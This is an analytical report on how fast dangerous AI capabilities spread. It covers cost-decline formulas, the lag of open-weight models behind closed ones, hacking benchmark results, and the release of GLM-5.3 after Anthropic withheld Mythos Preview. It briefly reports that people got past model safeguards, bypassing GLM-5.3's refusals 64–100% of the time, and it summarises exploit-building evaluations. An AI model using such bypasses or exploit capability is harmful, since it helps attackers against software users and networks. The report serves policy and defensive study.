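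AI also has far more uses than nuclear technology. AI Frontiers notes that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI has uses in almost every sector. Nuclear inspectors can also separate most civilian material from military material by its enrichment level. Iran's power reactor at Bushehr, for example, runs on uranium enriched to 4.5%, far below weapons grade. A general-purpose model's uses can't be separated as cleanly, because the skills that let it repair software may also let it attack software. Restricting the dangerous use may therefore mean losing much of the harmless use.

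The same commentary argues that having a nuclear weapon is a yes-or-no matter, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. That is a fair description of AI's value to a whole economy or army, but it is less convincing about particular harms, because an ability that improves gradually can still cross a dangerous threshold. Bomb yields also vary continuously, from thousands of tons of TNT to millions, and even the low end is enough to destroy a city. Similarly, a model's skill at biology could improve smoothly until it was just enough to get a novice past the last obstacle.

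Another difference is that states are easier to deter than anonymous individuals, which makes the nuclear record less reassuring for AI. A state that uses a nuclear weapon has territory, cities and leaders that its victim can strike in return. The threat of retaliation may be a large part of why no government has used one in war since 1945, though it is not a complete safeguard. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani bases that probably had nuclear roles, and SIPRI credits both sides with steps to avoid escalation. An anonymous person with a downloaded model may own nothing that a government could threaten, and investigators may never identify them. Decades without nuclear war among nine states that can threaten each other are therefore weak evidence about what would happen with millions of possessors whom nobody can threaten.

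A bomb does nothing until someone decides to use it, and its owner can lock it away for fifty years, as most owners have in effect done. An autonomous agent could cause harm that nobody intended, including the person who started it, so counting only the people with bad intentions might understate the risk. But this difference also limits what the nuclear precedent can prove. Once a bomb has gone off, better technology cannot help its victims stop the blast. An agent that tries to steal money or seize computers has to succeed at many steps, and at each one it may face defenders using a more capable AI.

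## How quickly does a fixed capability become cheap?

Critics of frontier-only control expect the cost of a dangerous capability to fall until a great many people can afford it. The cost of image recognition fell quickly. Pilz and colleagues report that training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs used to test image recognition, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Language models also became cheaper to train. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

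### Why the leader can stay ahead while capabilities spread

Pilz and colleagues explain these falls through compute efficiency, the performance that a developer gets for each dollar spent on training compute. Money buys operations, at a rate that depends on the price and speed of chips. Operations then produce performance, at a rate that depends on the quality of the training methods. If *i* is the investment, f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance, then the performance *p* is

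p = f_a(f_h(i))

Better chips improve f_h and better methods improve f_a. Either improvement lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more people can reach it (the access effect). It also lets a given budget buy more performance, so everybody's best model improves, including the leader's (the performance effect).

In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz describe a leading company, a smaller company and an individual. Each one's spending stays the same from year to year. The leader is the first to reach some capability X. As efficiency improves, the smaller company reaches X too, but by then the leader already has a more dangerous capability, Y. Eventually the individual also reaches X, so all three have it even though the order in which they advance hasn't changed.

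The example assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better chips and methods, and that people can use only models they train themselves. But leaders have raised their spending much faster than others. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, about twenty times as much as GPT-3. Leaders also keep many of their improvements secret. Both of these widen their lead, but everyone else can catch up sooner by using models that others have trained.

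The largest developers have kept spending heavily as training has become more efficient. Epoch AI points out that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while training methods were rapidly improving, because each improvement made a big training run more rewarding. But some improvements help trailing actors more than leaders. Distillation mostly widens access, since it produces a cheaper copy of abilities that the teacher model already has. The design changes in DeepSeek's V3 model, by contrast, should also help at the largest scales, so leaders who adopt them advance too.

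### How long a smaller budget has to wait

A simple formula gives the wait for an actor who has to train a model independently. Let C be what a capability costs when it first appears, B the trailing actor's budget, and *g* the factor by which the cost falls each year. After *t* years the capability costs C/g^t. The actor can afford it once that equals B, which happens after

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

Suppose the first model with some capability cost $1 billion, and a trailing actor has $1 million. If the cost of that capability falls sixfold each year, the actor can afford it after ln(1,000)/ln(6), or about 3.9 years. If the cost falls threefold each year, the wait is about 6.3 years.

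Waiting time depends on the logarithm of an actor's budget, so even enormous differences in wealth produce fairly modest differences in time. Someone with $10,000 has a hundredth of the second actor's budget but waits only 2.6 years longer at *g* = 6, or 4.2 years longer at *g* = 3. Likewise, a measure that made training ten times as expensive for trailing actors would delay them by 1.3 years at *g* = 6, or 2.1 years at *g* = 3.

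The formula covers only the computing cost of a successful training run. Salaries, data and failed attempts cost extra, and Pilz and colleagues stress that large training runs need talented engineers as well as chips. A group with a total budget of $1 million would therefore wait longer than the formula implies.

### How fast costs are falling

The figure of six comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which put the results of 179 AI models on 38 tests onto a single scale of capability. Companies usually improve their methods and enlarge their training runs at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. The researchers compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta had trained the models in each generation in the same way. This showed how much extra compute alone raises capability.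 They attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better methods, and found that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

This estimate is very uncertain. The three Llama generations gave yearly factors of roughly five, four and twenty, and the researchers could not explain why the last was so high. Their full range was from one (no progress) to fifty. They also excluded distilled models, so the estimate omits one of the main ways trailing actors catch up.

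Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI puts the yearly gain at about threefold for the expensive first stage of training, and higher if the later stages are included. Bengio and colleagues cite a range of twofold to sixfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, measures catching up directly. It tracks how the smallest amount of training compute used to reach each of several test scores changed over time. Between 2023 and 2025 that amount fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the results are averaged. Its author expected about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% chance that the figure would be between 2 and 200.

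Catching up may be faster than pushing the frontier forward, because a follower knows that the goal is reachable and can train on the leader's outputs. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment likewise knew that a bomb could work. But a critic replying to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* listed several ways test scores exaggerate the speed of catching up. Developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, and test questions leak into training data. Newer models also do more of their computing when they answer, which a count of training compute leaves out. The critic still thought that an estimate of threefold a year was too low.

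Improvements in chips increase all of these figures. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or grew 1.4-fold a year. Multiplying this by the gain from methods gives the total fall in cost, so if methods alone cut the cost sixfold a year, the total fall is about 8.4-fold a year.

The smallest developers may benefit much less. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small training runs, they could account for a gain of less than 100 times. Most of the rest came from innovations that help more in larger runs, above all the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence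 explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which one technique saves a tenth of the compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. Over eleven years, a gain of 22,000 times works out to about 2.5 times a year, and a gain of 100 times to only about 1.5 times a year.

The table applies the formula to four of these estimates, starting from a capability that first cost $1 billion.

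| Yearly gain from better methods | Yearly fall in cost, with cheaper chips | Wait with $1 million | Wait with $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, upper limit for small runs) | 2.1-fold | 9.3 years | 15.5 years |
| 3-fold (Epoch AI, first training stage) | 4.2-fold | 4.8 years | 8.0 years |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 8.4-fold | 3.2 years | 5.4 years |
| 20-fold (MIRI) | 28-fold | 2.1 years | 3.5 years |

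The value of *g* varies among developers because they differ so much in skill. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that, among smaller models, some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. At a sixfold yearly gain, a 61-fold disadvantage puts a developer about 2.3 years behind. Leading companies guard such advantages. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers.

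The compute needed to first reach a capability is also uncertain, and may be lower than outsiders think. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A threshold of 10^26, such as California's, can therefore miss frontier models, and since June Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers. If a capability first takes a tenth of the compute people assume, and the requirement falls 8.4-fold a year, trailing actors reach it about a year sooner than expected. McCandlish also expects progress to accelerate as AI takes over more of the research into better methods.

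### What changes when somebody publishes the weights

Even by the faster estimates, a person of modest means would have to wait years before they could afford to train their own model with a given capability. Open release can cut this wait to months, because one developer pays for the training and everyone else pays only to run the model. The wait then depends on the budget of the richest developer willing to release its model openly.

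Suppose that such a developer can spend $500 million. It will be able to reproduce the $1 billion capability within five months if costs fall sixfold a year, and within eight if they fall threefold. When it publishes the model, the person with $10,000 gets the capability too, instead of waiting more than six years at the faster rate. Both of the developer's delays are of the same order as the four-month average lag that Epoch AI reports for open-weight models.

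Running a model costs money, and the largest models need several specialised chips, but this cost has fallen even faster than the cost of training. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) use an estimate that it falls ninefold each year, the slowest rate available to them. At that rate, a job that costs $10,000 to run today would cost about $14 in three years.

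Better fine-tuning and scaffolding can also make a published model more capable after its release, so a model that was safely below a dangerous threshold when its developer tested it could cross that threshold later.

Users can also let a model compute for longer before it answers. Gundlach and colleagues adopt the hypothesis that halving the compute used to train a model and doubling the compute used to run it, or the reverse, leaves performance unchanged. If so, a model trained with a tenth of the compute could match a better one by working ten times as long on each problem. This would make little financial sense for a company with millions of customers. But it could suit a criminal who needs only a few answers, because paying ten times as much for each would cost much less than training a better model.

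Extra computing at the time of use can substitute for a stronger model only up to a point. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that it has so far brought sharply diminishing returns on time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. A weak model may get stuck on a long job, however long it runs.

### Do small budgets eventually catch up?

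The performance effect keeps the leader ahead only if further improvements are worth having, and Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that sometimes they are not. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget adds almost nothing there, and smaller developers have caught up. Gundlach and colleagues argue that language models will follow the same pattern, with "meek" models, made on small budgets, coming close to the best.

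Their argument uses loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Loss falls as training compute F grows, but with diminishing returns:

L = 1.7 + 1070 × F^(−0.155)

No amount of compute takes the loss below 1.7, and each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above that floor. Gundlach and colleagues compare two developers who both start with $1,000. One always spends $1,000 on a model, while the other multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Both have access to chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold a year.

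On these figures, the bigger spender's advantage in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years it falls to about 0.09, even though the bigger spender is by then spending more than 300,000 times as much. The gap shrinks because the bigger spender's loss is already near the floor, while the smaller spender's is still falling toward it.

The weak point is that loss may be a bad guide to what a model can do. Little ordinary text involves arithmetic, so learning to add barely improves a model's average loss, even though it is a useful skill. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss measured after the first training stage does not reflect the next stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and teaches it much of its coding and scientific problem-solving. Gundlach and colleagues say they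 are unsure whether their conclusion holds for models trained this way, or for models that compete against each other.

Evidence on whether cheaper or smaller models are actually catching up with the best is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes) were rapidly catching up with the best on a test of knowledge and reasoning. But a model that is cheap to use may have been very expensive to make. When they compared models by size instead, the gap seemed to stay constant or widen, and they called the data inconclusive. Progress among the best models does not seem to be slowing either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its general index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement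 learning.

Fogelson and colleagues, from the same MIT group, have since narrowed the claim. They proved that if a measure of performance has an upper limit, the performance gap between a fixed budget and a growing one must eventually close. If the measure has no limit, the gap normally lasts, unless the measure rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

Researchers can often measure the same ability in both ways. Suppose that a job consists of many steps, that a model fails at each step with probability ε, and that a single failure ruins the job. The number of steps in a job that the model completes half the time is

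n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69/ε

If errors are independent, a model that gets 99% of steps right has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance of completing 693. Someone who checks the work after every step would hardly notice the difference, but someone who leaves an agent to work alone could give the second model jobs about ten times as long.

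A cheap phone can now beat any human chess champion, so the best chess computer has no advantage over the phone when playing humans. The computer would still have a large advantage in a match against the phone.

Fogelson and colleagues suggest that if a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon, most of the harm is already possible, and further improvement matters much less. Developers with small budgets will eventually reach that absolute threshold. There may be no such threshold for how many targets an attacker can hit or how quickly an attacker can adapt to active defenders, so the newest model could keep its advantage in those areas.

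Pilz and colleagues and "Meek Models" both conclude that a fixed capability becomes cheap. They differ over how far ahead the leader will be by then, which matters most to people who hope to use new models to defend against old ones. If further gains in performance remain useful, defenders could have much better tools than attackers. If the useful abilities reach a limit, both sides will end up with similar tools, and safety will depend on whether attack or defence is easier.

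To test which view is right, researchers could track the best model that anyone trains from scratch for a fixed sum, such as $1 million, without distillation or borrowed weights. Over several years, they would compare its time horizon with that of the best model of any kind. A steady rise in the ratio of the best model's horizon to the fixed-budget model's would favour a lasting lead, and a fall would favour convergence. Tests scored out of 100% can't distinguish the two views, because their scores converge in either case. A few years of a widening gap would not be conclusive either, since Fogelson and colleagues show that even a gap that eventually closes has to grow first.

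## How far behind are open-weight models?

In 2026, most measurements put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Some tests suggest eight to ten months, which is still shorter than the year or two that many plans to restrict the frontier assume. The lag in months also doesn't show how capable the trailing models are, because frontier models improve a lot in half a year.

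### General ability

Epoch AI combines a model's scores on many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. On average, open-weight models lagged by four months, or 8 points on the index.

This method is generous to open models. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up with an earlier leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. When the researchers instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, released by the Chinese company Moonshot on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released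 on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. On best estimates alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the error ranges overlap widely, so Kimi K2.6 could count as having caught up under the 5% rule.

In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag of open models at three months. That figure covered almost three years, while the later one covered only five months, so the difference between them is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind.

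Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag for each release. The lag is the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first matched the open-weight model's score on another composite index to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model at the start of December 2026, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

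By 3 December the same model was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed. If, for example, a new open-weight leader appeared every four months and was always three months behind on its first day, the average lag over time would be five months. The lag at release matters more to defenders, because they have only until then to prepare.

These estimates apply to people who can run the largest open models, which many people can't. Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, has about a trillion weights, which take up roughly 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. A top gaming chip has about 32 gigabytes of memory. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer chips matched frontier performance within a year. A person with a good home computer was therefore up to a year behind, and could close most of that gap by renting bigger machines.

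### Hacking

Researchers have measured the lag more closely for hacking than for any other dangerous skill. In July 2026 AISI published tests of DeepSeek V4-Pro and of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. One part used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind.

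The other part used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. The main one, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a chain of 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. Its overall estimate of the lag was four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

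The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) independently reached a similar result. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

Later in July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it better than GLM-5.2 but far below the leading American models. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and scored how far each model got towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Those models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on an average of 20 flaws,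 while Kimi K3 did not achieve it on any.

On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between 28 and 29 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In earlier AISI tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. Real networks may be harder to attack, because the range has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But an attacker can try many targets. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 65%.

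In October, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. This gap is longer than AISI's estimate, partly because Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count the months back from late October. CAISI had already published a test of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, so the model's lag at release was at least a month shorter. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, put the gap at five months for one important skill, building complete attacks on software without human help.

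| Measured by | Ability | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI | General, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 6 months |
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | 3 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 4 months |
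| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General, on consumer hardware | August 2025 | A year or less |

### Why the estimates differ

Across 17 tests of various abilities, open models in 2026 were about four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. This is probably because their developers tune models to well-known tests or let the questions leak into the training data. Epoch AI says its four-month figure may be too low for the same reason.

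Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it about two months behind at most. CAISI then tested it on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in a different programming language. GLM-5.2 scored significantly below Opus 4.6, which was four months old. The table gives some of CAISI's scores, in per cent, for two open models and two closed ones.

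| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics, public) | 98 | 96 | 99 | 95 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, public) | 91 | 90 | 96 | 93 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software, public) | 75 | 74 | 81 | 90 |
| PortBench (rewriting software, private) | 42 | 44 | 78 | 80 |
| ExploitBench (attacking software, public) | 21 | not tested | 41 | 57 |

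Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, since ExploitBench is public and also shows a wide gap. It is much harder than the mathematics test, on which all four models score too close to full marks to show a gap. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so it is a mistake to compare models from several years on a single set of tests. On an old test, open models will appear to have caught up once they score near the maximum, even if they still trail on harder tasks.

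The measured lag also depends on the length of the task. Long attacks produce bigger differences in scores because one failure can end the attempt, but that alone wouldn't lengthen the lag in months. If GLM-5.2 equalled Opus 4.6 in every respect, it would get just as far through a 32-step attack. Instead, it kept pace up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. If the problem was planning, tests of short tasks will make open models look closer to the frontier than they are as autonomous agents.

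Other problems with testing make open models look worse than they are. AISI did not try to maximize their performance, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI found that a prompt recommended by Z.ai raised scores on the mathematics tests by 5 to 10%. GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench also rose from 21% in CAISI's report to 24% in the joint test two weeks later. Private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions from the developer, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published results. An attacker could also spend months fine-tuning a model for one purpose, which none of these testers did.

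Unreleased models, by contrast, probably make the true lag longer than the estimates, by an amount that outsiders can't measure. Raschka compares open models only with closed ones that the public can use. Epoch AI warns that companies don't always release their best models, so its estimate may also be too short. Most defenders gain nothing from the extra months, however. A hospital's security staff can't prepare with a model that only its developer can use, although they may benefit if the developer uses it to find flaws in software they run.

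The gap in ability between models can also differ from the gap in what people can do with them. CAISI and AISI tested the American models with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, but the public versions block many requests for help with hacking. An open-weight model that is six months behind may therefore be the most useful model available to someone planning a crime.

### Is a year or two a realistic assumption?

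If a plan had assumed that defenders would have a year to prepare, they would have had only four to seven months for hacking, according to AISI's estimate. Only the estimate for consumer hardware is close to a year, and it is an upper limit. Even the private tests, which show the longest lags, put them at less than a year.

The lag could grow, because it depends on a few companies choosing to publish the weights of their best models. On 3 December 2026 the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese companies had stopped publishing weights and nothing else had changed, the lag would have been about six months instead of three.

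It's also risky to forecast from past lags. They measure how long open models took to reach their current level after closed models did, and open models could take longer to match today's frontier. When AISI tested GLM-5.2, it warned that the result did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Year-to-year trends don't give a clear forecast either, since AISI found the lag in hacking shrinking, while Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag grew slightly.

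### How capable is a model that is six months behind?

A lag of six months could mean almost no difference in a field that has stopped improving, or a very large one in a field that is improving fast. Time horizons, the lengths of task that models complete half the time, make it possible to convert months into ability. METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. If open models follow the same path L months later, and horizons double every D months, then

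H_open = H_frontier × 2^(−L/D)

If horizons double every 3.6 months, an open model six months behind the frontier has a horizon a little under a third as long (2^(−6/3.6)), or about 8.5 hours. The longest horizon of any model in March 2025 was about one hour.

| Lag | Share of the frontier's horizon | Horizon if the frontier is at 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 56% | 15 hours |
| 4 months | 46% | 12.5 hours |
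| 6 months | 31% | 8.5 hours |
| 8 months | 21% | 5.8 hours |
| 10 months | 15% | 3.9 hours |
| 12 months | 10% | 2.7 hours |

These figures are illustrative and do not measure any open model. They assume that open models lag as far behind on long software tasks as on the tests used to estimate the lag, though AISI's results suggest that the lag on long tasks may be greater. They also assume a steady doubling rate. METR has also changed its tasks since March 2025, so the comparison with one hour is approximate.

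METR has directly measured few open models. It found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, had a horizon of just under an hour, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. That is a lag of more than eight months, when Epoch AI put the average general lag at three months. Like the cyber range results, this suggests that open models are further behind on long tasks than on short ones, though one model is weak evidence.

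Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a smaller gap. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and promotes open-source AI, fitted trends to METR's data and estimated that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. It also estimated that the length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, and calculated from this that they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. With METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag would make the ratio about 2.3.

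Mozilla also found that the horizons of open models were doubling every 3.9 months, faster than those of closed models. If both trends had continued, open models would have caught up in about 11 months. But METR's newer estimate of the doubling time at the frontier is shorter than Mozilla's estimate for open models, so there is now little reason to expect them to catch up.

The joint test of Kimi K3 is a rough check on the illustration. "The Last Ones" would take a human expert about 20 hours, and Kimi K3 completed slightly more than half of its steps on average. If the steps were equally long, that would be around ten hours of expert work in an undefended network. This makes a horizon of several hours plausible for the best open models of mid-2026, although stopping halfway through an attack isn't equivalent to completing a ten-hour task.

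The same capability has also become cheaper to use. On the tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, at their developers' advertised prices. A fixed budget would therefore cover about 45 times as many of these tasks with the open model.

Even if a restriction kept open models a full year behind, they would by this conversion have a horizon of 2.7 hours, well above the frontier of March 2025. If an eight-hour horizon were enough for some catastrophic misuse, extending the lag from six months to twelve would delay the danger by six months.

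## Has an open-weight model reached a level once withheld as dangerous?

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. By the end of August, less than five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model about as good at one of the skills behind that decision. The episode is the closest thing so far to a test of whether a fixed level of hacking ability is dangerous in itself.

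### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack built on one. Anthropic's researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they worried less about the model's skill at finding vulnerabilities than about its ability to turn them into the building blocks of an exploit and join those blocks into a complete attack. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* describes engineers waking up to find that the model had produced a complete exploit.

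Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it instead gave access to a few dozen organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic expected others to build a comparable model, so it wanted these organisations to find and fix flaws before attackers had one.

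The public got a guarded version of the same capability within about two months. According to Masnick and Gellis on the technology blog Techdirt, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone in early June and limited a related model, Mythos 5, to vetted companies. If a request to Fable 5 looked dangerous, the service passed it to a weaker model. On 12 June Anthropic temporarily shut off both models because the US government had imposed export controls on them after someone got past the safeguards. Anthropic was still withholding the capability without safeguards, which is what an open-weight release provides.

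### What Z.ai did before releasing GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws.

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model, and reports that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". The company had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, concludes that the model's skill at building exploits went beyond what its designers were aiming for.

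GLM-5.2's weights, the most expensive part of GLM-5.3, had been public since June. Even if Z.ai had never released GLM-5.3, another skilled developer could have tried to train GLM-5.2 to the same level.

For safety, Z.ai gave selected security partners early access in controlled settings and added protections against misuse. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security companies as testing partners. By the time of the announcement, the partners had used the model to find 2,436 verified vulnerabilities, more than 1,000 of them medium or high risk, in 269 software projects.

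The reporters Baptista and Chen describe the protections as screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals come with the weights. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this comparison, but AISI had found something similar when it tested an earlier Chinese model's refusals.

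Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) dates the release to August, and the two-week delay would have ended on the 28th. That study used the model to attack Firefox through fixes that had not yet reached users. The model's download page later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month, though one user may download it many times.

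Z.ai defended the release as a challenge to restricted access, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers need advanced tools as much as the large companies Anthropic had selected. The argument has some merit, because Project Glasswing left out most of the world's defenders. But Z.ai's own trusted partners had the finished model for two weeks before everyone else, while Anthropic's had months.

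### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview

On 29 September Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 built working browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%), compared with 56 (13.7%) for Mythos Preview. If the attempts were independent, chance would often produce a difference of two or three percentage points, so the test is not good evidence that either model was better.

In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 also came close to Mythos Preview, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench, where CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57%. Z.ai's scores for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 were within half a percentage point of those from the joint British and American test in July, which makes its score for GLM-5.3 easier to believe. Japan's AI Safety Institute also judged GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*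 (2026).

ExploitBench tests models on 41 Chrome flaws, all of which Google has already fixed. A model is told about a flaw and earns credit for each of 16 capabilities it achieves on the way to a full exploit, so it can score 54% while completing few exploits. Anthropic's test included 410 attempts, which would be consistent with ten tries at each flaw.

This kind of test leaves out much of what a criminal has to do. The model doesn't have to discover the flaw, and the exploit doesn't work on updated versions of Chrome. A real attack may also need more than one flaw. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) reports that the security company XBOW had to combine three flaws when it used such a model to build an attack that went from Chrome to running code on Windows. An attacker must then get victims to visit a page, avoid detection, and find something worth stealing.

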